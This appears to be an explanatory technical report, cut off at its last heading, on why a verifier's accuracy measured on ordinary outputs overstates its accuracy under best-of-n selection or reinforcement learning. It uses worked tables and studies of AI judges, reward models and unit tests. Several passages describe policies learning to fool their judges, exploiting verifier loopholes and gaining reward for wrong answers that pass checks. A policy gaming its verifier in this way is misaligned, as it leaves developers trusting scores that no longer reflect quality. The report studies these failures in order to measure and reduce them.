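# Why a verifier's accuracy on ordinary outputs overstates its accuracy under optimization

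## What a verifier's accuracy measures and what optimization does with it

In machine learning, a verifier is anything that scores an output, or accepts or rejects it, as a substitute for finding out whether the output is actually good. Developers rely on verifiers because a person would otherwise have to read every program, check every calculation or try out every piece of advice. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 verifiers for robots, defines a verifier as a mapping from a context and a candidate to a score. For a language model, the context is the prompt, the candidate is the model's answer, and the score is either a pass/fail verdict or a number. The model that produces the answers is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

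Unit tests are the most familiar example. A programmer lists some inputs and the result a correct program should return for each, and a program passes if it returns all of those results. A wrong program also passes if it is right on those inputs. HumanEval is a benchmark of short programming tasks. When researchers expanded its tests 80-fold, measured pass rates fell by up to 19 to 29 percent, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors.

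A reward model is a neural network trained on human comparisons. People read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and the network learns to score the preferred answer higher. It may also learn to score answers on features that merely accompanied the preferred ones, such as length.

An AI judge is a language model that delivers the verdict itself, sometimes without a reference answer. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, gave such judges a grade-school word problem from the GSM8K collection and a proposed solution, and asked, "Is the final answer of this solution correct? Answer Yes or No." The score depended on how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No". One solution correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The strongest judge in the main experiments scored it 0.82 out of 1 and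 accepted it.

Developers can use a verifier to grade finished outputs, as when a laboratory reports how many benchmark problems its model solved. They can also use it to optimize outputs, by keeping the ones that score high or training the policy to produce more of them. In this report, optimized outputs are those selected using the verifier's score or produced by a policy trained on it, and all others are ordinary outputs. Developers nearly always measure a verifier's accuracy on ordinary outputs.

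### The rates, on one table

Measuring a verifier's accuracy requires a gold label for each output. A gold label is the best available record of whether the output is correct, and it is not used in the optimization. Suppose a policy has written 1,000 ordinary answers, of which 600 are correct.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct by gold label | 540 | 60 | 600 |
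| Wrong by gold label | 80 | 320 | 400 |
| Total | 620 | 380 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of right verdicts, (540 + 320) / 1,000 = 86%. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, 540 / 600 = 90%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, 80 / 400 = 20%. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, 540 / 620 = 87%.

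Real verifiers differ greatly in the kinds of errors they make. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Gupta and Joshi cite a rule-based checker that rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model doing the same job rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

Researchers often evaluate verifiers that return a number by pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the better output gets the higher score. Benchmarks for reward models usually compute it on two answers to the same prompt. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a similar measure that uses every possible pairing of a correct output with a wrong one. The table yields 600 × 400 = 240,000 such pairs. The verifier accepts the correct answer and rejects the wrong one in 172,800 of them, does the reverse in 4,800, and ties in 62,400. Counting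 each tie as half gives an AUC of 0.85, while random guessing would give 0.5.

A judge that outputs a numerical score has a false positive rate only once someone chooses a threshold for accepting answers. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of the correct answers before training began. At these thresholds, the judges' false positive rates ranged from 16% to 56%.

All of these figures depend on both the verifier and the outputs it is tested on. In *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) studied a checker that determines without error whether a GSM8K answer is in the required format. They computed its AUC against full success, which requires both the right answer and the right format. As training taught the policy the format, the AUC fell from 0.922 to 0.519. The checker still judged format perfectly, but nearly all the remaining failures were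 correctly formatted wrong answers, which it cannot detect.

### Two ways to optimize against a verifier

Best-of-n leaves the policy unchanged. The developer draws n outputs for one prompt, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one. A similar method for pass/fail verifiers is rejection sampling, in which the developer draws until the verifier accepts an output. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) measures the benefit as the verifier's precision minus the policy's accuracy. If all the prompts behind the table were equally hard, the gain would be 87% minus 60%, or 27 points, and the table would have predicted it well. More can go wrong with numerical scores, because the best of 1,000 draws comes from the extreme top of the score range, where a test set of 1,000 outputs has almost no examples.

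In reinforcement learning, the verifier's verdict becomes the reward, and training changes the policy. Under GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used method, the policy writes a group of, say, eight answers to one prompt. The verifier gives each a 1 or a 0, and the algorithm subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the verifier accepts two of the eight, those two each get about +1.73 and the other six about −0.58. Training then makes answers like the first two more probable and answers like the rest less probable. A wrong answer that the verifier accepts gets the same value as a correct one. Each step starts from the policy that the previous one produced, and a run has many steps (150 to 250 in Wang's case, with 64 answers per step). GRPO therefore amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives, as Gupta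 and Joshi point out.

The usual measure of how far optimization has moved the outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each output sampled from the optimized policy, it takes the natural logarithm of how many times more probable that output is under the optimized policy than under the original one, then averages over many outputs. The result is in nats. Zero means that nothing has changed, and 5 nats means that a typical output has become roughly 150 times as probable. In one of Wang's pairings of policy and judge, the policy had moved 5.0 to 7.3 nats by the time the judge's FPR had risen 30% of the way from its starting value to 100%. In another, it had moved 13.5 to 15.8 nats by that point. KL divergence measures only the size of the change, so it can be the same for a policy that has learned arithmetic and one that has learned to fool its judge.

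### The claim and its limits

A verifier's error rate on ordinary outputs is not an estimate of its error rate on optimized outputs, and anyone who uses it as one will usually overestimate the verifier's accuracy under optimization.

With 400 wrong answers and an observed FPR of 20%, the 95% interval runs from about 16% to 24%. Ten times as many labels from the same population would narrow it to about 19% to 21%. But both intervals estimate the FPR on that population, which the developer no longer needs once the policy has changed.

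The direction of a verifier's errors also matters. A verifier overrates some outputs and underrates others, and on a fixed test set the two kinds of error can balance. Optimization keeps or reinforces the overrated outputs and discards the underrated ones. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain in *Embedded Agency* that an estimate can be unbiased over all the options and still be biased for the option chosen because its estimate was highest. Accordingly, FPRs in Wang's runs rose well above their starting values during training.

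A verifier's accuracy on ordinary outputs does not always overstate its accuracy under optimization. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a judge calibrated on answers from four other models and then frozen. On the answers that the policy wrote during training, 25,600 per run, the judge's average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, so any error in that average was an underestimate. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), a frozen critic ranked correct answers above wrong ones about as well after 310 training steps as at the start. Its initial AUC was therefore still a good estimate, but confirming this required labels on the training outputs. Gupta and Joshi found that almost all published error rates for verifiers come from fixed sets of outputs.

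Static accuracy, the accuracy on a fixed set of ordinary outputs, appears to predict some of what happens under optimization. Over Wang's 12 pairings of policy and judge, judges with a higher AUC at the start tended to end up less deeply fooled, with a rank correlation of −0.69 and a wide interval (−0.94 to −0.14). Gupta and Joshi come close to denying any such link when they conclude that accuracy before training "says little about robustness during it", although elsewhere in the survey they allow that it coarsely predicts the direction of training. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) reports that a measure of exposure, recorded before training, was far better than static accuracy at predicting which of a judge's loopholes the policy would go on to exploit. A general measure of a judge's quality can plausibly indicate how badly the judge will be fooled without indicating which loopholes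 the policy will use.

### Verifiers that make no errors

The exception is a verifier that is right on every output the policy can reach. It loses no accuracy under optimization, because its error rate stays at zero however the outputs shift. This condition is hard to confirm from a test set. If a verifier rejects all of 400 wrong answers, its true FPR could still be as high as about 0.75% at 95% confidence, and training can make rare outputs common. Even a perfect verifier does not guarantee that the policy improves. When Wang used the gold label as the reward, the larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, but the smaller policy showed no detectable gain.

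Proof checkers come nearest to the ideal. Lean is a language in which mathematicians write proofs for a computer to check, and its kernel, the core program that does the checking, accepts a proof only if every step follows. The kernel certifies that the formal statement is proved, but it doesn't check whether that statement says what its author intended. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) showed that the two can differ by auditing five widely used collections of Lean problems and their variants. Its automatic checks raised 4,833 warnings, 398 of them with a machine-checked certificate that something was wrong. Some mistakes are easy to make because of Lean's conventions. Subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and division by zero returns zero. In one problem, the translator had written a condition that nothing could satisfy.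 Anything follows from contradictory assumptions, so the kernel correctly accepted a trivial proof.

The software around the kernel can also fail. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a bug let one proof command report success without a kernel-checked proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues trace at least three claimed solutions by the prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to this bug.

Careful projects reduce what people have to take on trust. *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (2026), a large formal proof of a result about Fourier series, puts the main theorems and the definitions they need into one 170-line file. A reader can check what the theorems state from those lines and Lean's standard mathematical library, and a separate tool confirms that the proof establishes exactly those statements. For most of what people ask of language models, nobody can write a comparable formal statement of what a correct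 answer must satisfy.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about monetary policy, that a regularity found in past data tends to break down once someone uses it "for control purposes". For a verifier, the regularity is the link between score and quality among ordinary outputs, and selecting or training on the score uses that link for control.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, divide such failures into four kinds. The division was Garrabrant's. He had proposed it in an earlier post, and Manheim helped him to write it up, as he explained in MIRI's *New paper* (2018), a note on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In terms of scores and outputs, the four effects are:

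- Regressional: the score contains noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for noise.
- Extremal: selection reaches outputs so unusual that the old relation between score and quality no longer holds.
- Causal: someone raises the score by changing a feature that went along with quality without producing it.
- Adversarial: an agent with goals of its own exploits the score and so breaks its link to quality.

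Two of these need adjusting for verifiers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) treats the causal effect as a generalization of the regressional one. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to reward length, and selection then yields longer answers that are no better. In an experiment, this looks much like selection for noise. The paper also predicts no adversarial effects, on the ground that its models were too weak to manipulate a reward model. That reasoning holds for deliberate manipulation, but an optimizer can also find and exploit a verifier's errors just by searching for higher scores. Here, "adversarial effect" covers both cases.

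*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the classification's "adversarial" category is too broad to be of much use and that the regressional effect does not seem to be what the original law was about. Manheim and Garrabrant concede that their categories do not match what Goodhart first discussed. The division is still useful for verifiers because the effects tend to appear at different strengths of optimization. Demski and Garrabrant put the regressional effect first, then the causal, the extremal and the adversarial, and warn against assuming that a remedy for one fixes the others. A reward model that works when a developer uses it to pick the best of four answers may still fail after a thousand steps of training.

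## Why accuracy depends on the outputs judged as well as on the verifier

A verifier can become less accurate without any optimization, simply because it receives different outputs. Let p be the share of outputs that are correct. Then

accuracy = p · TPR + (1 − p) · (1 − FPR)

For the 1,000 answers in the table above, overall accuracy is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.86. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the verifier's accuracy on correct outputs and its accuracy on wrong ones, with the weights set by p.

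It is natural to treat p as a fact about the policy and the two rates as facts about the verifier. But the rates are averages too. Write a(y) for the probability that the verifier accepts an output y, which for a test suite is normally 0 or 1. The FPR is the average of a(y) over the wrong outputs, each counted as often as it occurs:

FPR = Σ P(y | wrong) · a(y)

The TPR is the same kind of average, taken over the correct outputs. The verifier determines a(y), but the policy and the prompts determine how often each y occurs. A verifier's FPR is therefore defined only for a particular population of outputs.

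If only p changes, the TPR and FPR stay the same, and the developer can calculate the new accuracy and precision in advance. Suppose the TPR is 90%, the FPR is 20%, and harder questions lower p from 0.6 to 0.1. Accuracy then falls from 86% to 81%, and precision falls from 87% to 33%. But if the policy starts making different mistakes, the FPR itself changes, and the developer can't predict the new FPR from the old one.

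### Two kinds of wrong answer

Suppose a verifier accepts 5% of plain errors and 80% of convincing ones. If 5% of the wrong answers are convincing, its false positive rate is 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 80% = 8.75%. If 80% of them are convincing, the same verifier has a false positive rate of 0.20 × 5% + 0.80 × 80% = 65%.

Overall accuracy can hide this. Suppose the policy also becomes correct more often, and the verifier accepts 98% of correct answers throughout:

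| Per 10,000 outputs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 4,000 | 9,500 |
| Correct outputs accepted | 3,920 | 9,310 |
| Wrong outputs | 6,000 | 500 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 525 | 325 |
| FPR | 8.75% | 65% |
| Accuracy | 93.95% | 94.85% |
| Precision | 88.2% | 96.6% |

Accuracy and precision both rise, although the verifier now accepts 65% of the remaining wrong answers. Accuracy would have dropped to 60% if the share of correct answers had stayed at 40%. Keeping only the answers the verifier accepts used to raise that share by 48 percentage points and now raises it by less than 2. If the verdict is used as a training reward, the wrong answers it accepts receive the full reward.

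Some wrong answers are much more likely to fool a verifier than others. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed the verdicts of eight AI judges on 11,015 wrong answers to competition maths problems. On average, a judge accepted about half of them. If all the answers had been equally convincing and the judges had erred independently, about 15% would have got past six or more judges, but a third did.

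Weng and Huang (2026), in *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead*, built both obvious and subtle errors to test video verifiers. In one task, a shell game with an object hidden under one of three cups, the verifier scores a true account of the object's path and a false one. When the false account began under a visibly wrong cup, the true account scored higher in 85% to 96% of comparisons. When the false account began and ended correctly but went wrong in between, that share fell to between 46% and 58%, where guessing gives 50%. These ranges cover six of twelve pairings of model and task, on this game and a similar one with switches. A clear drop was one of the conditions for inclusion, so the ranges show how large the gap can be but not how large it usually is. Changing the verifier's procedure can also change which errors are convincing. On a related test with the same games, three of four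 models did far better when they wrote out their reasoning before answering.

The accuracy of a medical test also depends on the patients tested. Doctors call a test's TPR its sensitivity and its true negative rate (TNR, equal to 1 − FPR) its specificity, and both can change with the mix of patients. In 1978 David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein reviewed diagnostic tests that had entered practice with high hopes and then proved disappointing, including a blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen, a marker of bowel cancer. They blamed part of the disappointment on the narrow range of patients in the early studies. A test looks more accurate on people with advanced disease and healthy volunteers than on people with early disease and people with similar illnesses. Epidemiologists now call this the spectrum effect.

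### Stronger generators make errors that are harder to catch

For language models, the most direct evidence comes from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025). In this study, 15 models answered maths problems, knowledge questions and reasoning puzzles, and each model then judged answers from all 15 without a reference answer. All the answers were ordinary outputs. In studies like this, the model that writes the answers is called the generator.

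When Qwen2.5-72B judged maths answers, it accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak generator, but 83% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B (these percentages are its FPR for each generator). The comparison used only problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, with one wrong answer per generator for each problem. Since the problems were the same for both generators, the difference in FPR came from the answers.

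The judge and generator in the second pairing are both Qwen models, and a judge may miss the same errors as related models, so the effect might be larger for this pair than in general. But nearly all the judges showed the same trend in all three subjects, as did two additional judges that reason at length before giving a verdict.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the trend to the kinds of mistakes generators make. Weak generators contradict themselves or make basic arithmetic errors, while a strong generator may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from that oversight to a wrong answer. To test this explanation, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini check 98,782 wrong answers for surface errors, and it found fewer as the generators got stronger. This result closely fits the example of plain and convincing errors. However, it is weaker evidence than the error rates themselves, because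 the language model that checked the answers may also miss mistakes in fluent solutions.

The effect also appears with unit tests, which only run the program, so fluency cannot be the whole explanation. Iyengar used the original HumanEval tests as the verifier and a much larger expanded set as the gold label. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the rank correlation between a model's accuracy and the tests' FPR was 0.97, replicating a pattern Stroebl and colleagues reported in 2024. A likely reason is that a strong model's wrong programs fail only on rare inputs, which a short list of tests leaves out. Part of the rise may also occur because the tasks that stronger models still fail are the ones with the least thorough tests.

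Some of the increase in the false positive rate can come from a badly placed threshold. Iyengar also compared wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-8B under 19 reward models. At a fixed threshold, the stronger model's wrong answers passed more often with 16 of the 19. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the difference disappeared, and the stronger model's wrong answers passed more often with only 9 of the 19. The reward models had been giving higher scores to the stronger model's answers in general, whether right or wrong.

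A similar effect may explain part of the fall from 68% to 17%, since the judges in that study also accepted slightly more correct answers from stronger generators. But resetting a threshold requires gold labels for the new generator's answers, and a verifier that returns only a verdict has no threshold to reset.

Comparing two answers from the same generator removes most of this effect, because a general rise in scores lifts both. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests judges this way, showing each judge one correct and one wrong answer from a single generator and requiring it to pick the correct one in both orders of presentation. Because every pair has one answer of each kind, p cannot affect the result either.

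Nine judges were trained on answers to olympiad-style maths problems from older generators, which solved 17% to 26% of such problems. The judges were then tested on answers from mostly newer generators, which solved 42% to 50%. All nine did worse on the stronger generators' answers than on the weaker ones' answers to the same questions, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions that depend more on knowledge, the losses were 0.1 to 1.8 points.

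When the judges were instead trained on the stronger generators' answers, their accuracy on such answers was 0.3 to 7.6 points higher on the maths problems. The losses from not training on these answers are far smaller than the changes in FPR reported above. The judges and the training differ too much for a strict comparison, but one would expect smaller losses if part of the rise in FPR were general leniency.

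### Difficulty and the averages over questions

A verifier's accuracy depends on the questions as well as the answers. Zhou and colleagues sorted their problems into four groups by how often the 15 models solved them, and found that judges recognized correct answers less reliably as the problems got harder. Gupta and Joshi report that one judge in this study, apparently GPT-4o, rejected 49.0% of correct answers on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest.

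Judges often solve the problem themselves and compare results, so a judge that gets the problem wrong will reject a correct answer. In 39.1% of its false rejections on hard problems, GPT-4o had made a mistake in its own solution. Ordinary judges' true negative rate (TNR), the share of wrong answers they reject, showed no clear trend with difficulty, but the two judges that reasoned at length caught more errors on easier problems.

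A judge that accepts only answers matching its own can do worse than a coin toss. If it always gets a three-option question wrong, it rejects every correct answer, so its TPR is 0. It also accepts the wrong answers that match its own, which are half of them if the generator's wrong answers split evenly between the two wrong options. Its TNR is then 0.5, and its balanced accuracy is 0.25. Zhou and colleagues found balanced accuracy below 0.5 on their hardest reasoning puzzles, some of which have only three options.

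When error rates vary from question to question, one overall TPR and FPR can give bad forecasts even for the population they were measured on. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Iyengar compared taking the majority vote of nine judge calls on each answer with relying on a single call. With 64 candidate answers per question, the forecast based on the overall rates was that voting would add 10.0 points, but it added only 4.8. A forecast based on each question's own rates was 4.6.

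Pooling outputs from different questions can also inflate AUC. Iyengar examined a language model that scores software patches for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming issues. Its AUC was 0.79 across all patches but 0.75 when patches were compared only with others for the same issue. The model gave higher scores on issues that the programming agent solved more often, so part of its apparent skill was telling easy issues from hard ones. That doesn't help with best-of-n, which requires choosing among patches for the same issue.

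### Choosing a verifier on the wrong errors

Changing the mix of errors in the outputs can reverse the accuracy ranking of two verifiers. Weng and Huang tested eight verifiers, made from four models with and without written reasoning, on statements about 400 natural videos. A true statement might be that some jars are partly hidden when a cell phone first appears. The false statements were wrong either about the event itself (the phone never appears) or only about a detail (the jars are fully visible when it first appears).

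A developer who selected the verifier that was best at rejecting denials would always have chosen InternVL3.5-38B, run without written reasoning. On new videos with altered details, it was right 54.1% of the time, compared with 63.0% for a verifier selected for its accuracy on altered details, a difference of 8.9 points (95% interval 2.5 to 15.3). But on denials, InternVL was right 81.9% of the time and the other choice 55.8%. InternVL's accuracy on denials depended little on the video. In a related run, it scored 86.5% with the video and 74.6% without it.

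Altered details are also a more realistic test than denials. Weng and Huang had another model answer questions about the videos and labelled 100 of its wrong answers by hand. Of these, 73 got a detail wrong and 3 denied the event. Each verifier also picked the best of five answers from that model. The verifier selected on denials raised accuracy from 44% to about 48%, and the one selected on altered details raised it to about 53%.

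### Large and varied test sets

A test set of wrong answers from many models, on many subjects and at every level of difficulty, is worth having because it is more likely to include convincing errors. But its FPR is still an average, weighted by which models the developer happened to use and how many answers each contributed. Optimization weights outputs differently because it selects them by the verifier's own score.

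The old FPR limits the new one when the shift is small. If no wrong answer becomes more than r times as common among the wrong answers, the new FPR is at most r times the old one, because no term in the sum can grow by more than that factor. With an FPR of 8.75% and r = 2, the new rate cannot exceed 17.5%. In the example above, convincing errors became 16 times as common, so the limit is 140%, which is uninformative because no rate can exceed 100%.

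Variety helps more if the developer reports a separate error rate for each kind of mistake. Anyone who knew the 5% and 80% error rates in the example could calculate the FPR for any mixture of plain and convincing errors. But the developer would need to know the kinds in advance and have enough examples of each. If 5% of 400 wrong answers are convincing, there are only 20 convincing ones. If the verifier accepts 16 of those, the 95% interval for its true acceptance rate on convincing errors runs from about 58% to 92%, and the predicted FPR after the shift could range from 48% to 75%.

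A mistake that makes up one in 10,000 wrong answers will probably not appear in a test set with 4,000 wrong answers. If the verifier always accepts that mistake, its false positive rate would be 100% on the outputs of a policy that came to make no other mistake.

Weng and Huang advise testing a verifier on the errors it will face. Iyengar concludes that developers must measure its accuracy again whenever the generator changes, and reinforcement learning changes the generator at every step.

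## How selection and training change which outputs the verifier sees

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning both start from the ordinary outputs and make some more common and others rarer, depending on the verifier's score. For best-of-n, and for an idealized form of training, a short calculation gives the exact size of the change.

### Best-of-n

Let P(y) be the probability that the policy writes output y for a given prompt. Let F(y) be the probability that a random ordinary output scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two different outputs share a score, y wins when no draw beats it and at least one draw is y itself. The probability of that is

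Pₙ(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive this formula. When each single output is very improbable, as with long texts, it is nearly the same as

Pₙ(y) ≈ n · F(y)ⁿ⁻¹ · P(y)

With n = 10, an output with a median score becomes about 51 times rarer, and one at the 90th percentile becomes about 3.9 times as common. An output at the very top of the score range becomes ten times as common.

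Best-of-n selection can make an output at most n times as common. An output y can win only if it is among the n draws, and each draw is y with probability P(y), so y wins with probability at most n · P(y). The same limit holds for any group of outputs, such as all answers that contain a particular mistake. If a mistake appears in one in 10,000 ordinary answers, it can appear in at most 1% of best-of-100 winners, however bad the verifier is.

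The KL divergence is the average of ln(n · F(y)ⁿ⁻¹) over the winners. Among winners, ln F(y) averages −1/n, so

KL = ln n + (n − 1) · (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives 1.4 nats for n = 10, 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Many papers treated it as exact until Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. It overstates the shift when scores tie, including when the same output is drawn twice. In their example, a policy outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and the verifier gives 1 the higher score. For large n, best-of-n almost always returns 1, so the shift approaches ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps growing with n. For long texts with distinct scores, the error is usually negligible because it is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely output.

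The divergence produced by best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n, so matching the 13.5 to 15.8 nats that training reached in one of Wang's pairings would take roughly 2 million to 20 million draws per prompt.

### Training with a KL penalty

Developers often discourage a policy from drifting by subtracting a penalty from its reward. Training then tries to maximize

average score − β · KL

where the KL divergence is measured from the original policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximizes this is

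P*(y) = P(y) · exp(score(y)/β) / Z

The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to one. P* maximizes the objective because, for any policy Q, substituting the definition of P* into the objective gives β · ln Z minus β times the KL divergence of Q from P*. The first term does not depend on Q, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when Q equals P*.

Only differences in score matter. If one output scores β higher than another, the optimum multiplies its probability relative to the other's by e, about 2.7. A difference of 7β multiplies it by about 1,100. The largest possible factor depends on the range of scores relative to β, and no longer on the number of samples.

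The optimum P* shows what the objective rewards, but a real training run may approach it slowly or stop well short of it. The run has to use one set of network weights for all prompts. It also learns only from outputs that the policy actually writes, which affects which verifier errors the policy can learn to trigger.

### A rare error with the highest score

Suppose 0.1% of ordinary outputs are wrong answers that the verifier scores above every correct one. A test set of 500 ordinary outputs has about a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of containing none of them. If it contains one, the developer sees a single bad score among 500.

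Suppose also that half of the ordinary outputs are correct and that the verifier ranks every correct output above every wrong answer except the rare errors. The rare errors are then 0.2% of the wrong answers, and the verifier's AUC is 0.998. Best-of-n returns a rare error whenever the n draws include one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Draws | Winner is a rare error | Winner is correct |
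|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 98.9% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 37% |

Selection with this verifier works extremely well at ten draws, but at 1,000 it does worse than no selection. The policy and the verifier are the same in every row, and noise does not contribute to the decline because each output has a fixed score. The next section covers the separate problem that noisy scores cause.

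Training can have the same effect. If the rare errors score 7β above every other output, their share under P* is at least

0.001 · e⁷ / (0.001 · e⁷ + 0.999) ≈ 52%

With all other scores equal, the share would be 2% for a lead of 3β and 96% for a lead of 10β. The developer controls β, so the same verifier can look safe or unsafe depending on the penalty. Halving β turns a lead of 7β into one of 14β and raises the share to 99.9%.

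If all the other outputs score alike, the 52% case has a KL divergence of about 2.9 nats. Best-of-100 has a larger divergence, 3.6 nats, but returns a rare error only 9.5% of the time.

### Accept/reject filters

Best-of-n selects the rare error because it scores higher than the correct answers. A filter that only accepts or rejects does not rank the outputs it accepts, so the error passes along with most of the correct answers, which are far more common.

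In rejection sampling on a single task, every draw is an ordinary output, so the verifier's false positive rate is the same on the thousandth draw as on the first. But the user sees only accepted answers, so every wrong answer the user sees is a false positive.

HumanEval has a task that asks for the positive numbers in a list. The model CodeGen-6B wrote a program that selected the right numbers but cut off everything after the decimal point. The program passed because the benchmark's original tests used only whole numbers. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) gives this as one of several examples of false positives. Sampling more programs does not expose a mistake that the tests cannot detect.

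A single draw is correct and accepted with probability p · TPR, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p) · FPR. The share of delivered answers that are correct is therefore

p · TPR / (p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR)

This is the filter's precision, and on a single task no number of draws can raise the success rate above it. With p = 0.2, a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, the ceiling is 0.18 / 0.26, or 69%. Halving the FPR would raise it to 82%, while a perfect TPR would raise it only to 71%. More draws can mostly make up for a low TPR, but not for a high FPR.

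The developer needs 1 / 0.26, or about 3.8, draws on average to get one output that the filter accepts. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) proves this formula. It also shows that if the developer limits how far selection may move the outputs and then relaxes that limit, performance with a fixed verifier eventually stops changing.

With a fixed budget of N draws, the filter may accept none of them. Iyengar gives the exact probability of delivering a correct answer:

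S = (a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

Here a is the probability that a draw is correct and accepted, and s is the probability that it is accepted. In the example, a = 0.18 and s = 0.26.

| Draws | Delivers a correct answer | Delivers a wrong answer | Correct, if the FPR were zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 8% | 18% |
| 4 | 48% | 22% | 55% |
| 16 | 69% | 31% | 96% |
| 64 | 69% | 31% | 100% |

With one draw, no correct answers are lost to false positives, and with four, only a few are. Someone who ran this filter with only a few draws could easily believe it was nearly perfect. By 16 draws, the filter has almost reached its ceiling, while a filter with no false positives would still be improving.

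The same gap appears in practice. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) compared coverage, which is how often at least one of many samples was correct, with how often common selection methods picked a correct one. Coverage came close to 100%, but majority voting and selection by a reward model both stopped improving before 100 samples. Using samples from that study, Iyengar found that majority voting with Llama-3-8B-Instruct stayed near 43% accuracy on competition maths problems while coverage reached 98%.

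### Hard tasks and the falling average

The filter's precision falls as the budget grows across a set of tasks, even though it is the same at every budget on a single task. Stroebl and colleagues saw this in their experiments and at first found it surprising, since earlier draws don't influence later ones.

This happens because easy tasks leave the pool early. When a policy usually solves a task, the filter accepts a correct answer within a draw or two. The policy rarely succeeds on most of the remaining tasks, so most of the answers that then pass are wrong.

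Stroebl and colleagues built a simple model of this with values observed for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In the model, 58% of tasks are easy and the policy gets them right 87% of the time. The other 42% are hard, and the policy gets them right 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of wrong ones on both kinds of task. These values give the following results:

| Attempt | Share of unfinished tasks that are easy | Share of programs accepted at this attempt that are wrong |
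|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 16% |
| 2 | 17% | 42% |
| 3 | 3% | 58% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 62% |

After one attempt, 56% of all tasks have a correct program and 11% have a wrong one. With unlimited attempts, these figures rise to 72% and 28%, so the extra attempts add about 16 points of correct programs and 17 points of wrong ones. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the developer should stop after two attempts, even if generating programs takes no resources. If wrong programs do no harm, more attempts always help.

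In the experiments on real samples, Stroebl and colleagues set the penalty for a wrong program at four times the reward for a correct one. With that penalty, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for each of the four models they plotted. The accepted programs got worse quickly with Llama 3.1 70B and slowly with the Code Llama models, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

Stroebl and colleagues also concluded that weak models often cannot catch up with a strong one by resampling. For many of the models they tested, accuracy among accepted programs was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt. This is compatible with Iyengar's finding that the wrong programs of stronger models pass the HumanEval tests more often, because the two results concern different rates. Stroebl and colleagues mostly use "false positive rate" for the share of *accepted* programs that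 are wrong, while the FPR here is the share of *wrong* programs that are accepted. Suppose that the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and that the tests accept all correct programs, 1.5% of the weak model's wrong programs and 28% of the strong model's. About 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are then wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's. The tests miss a larger share of the strong model's errors, but it makes so few errors that a smaller share of its accepted programs is wrong.

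Iyengar's formula can forecast success rates when averaged over tasks of different difficulty. On maths and programming tasks with a simulated verifier, Iyengar fitted it to 32 samples per task and predicted success at up to 8,192 samples. The average error was 1.9 percentage points, compared with 7.6 for a power law fitted to the same samples, because the power law kept predicting growth after success had levelled off. With real programming tests as the verifier, the formula's advantage shrank to 0.6 points. When the developer instead picked the software patch with the highest score, the power law did better, with an error of 1.6 points compared with the formula's 3.3.

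### The ROC curve near zero false positives

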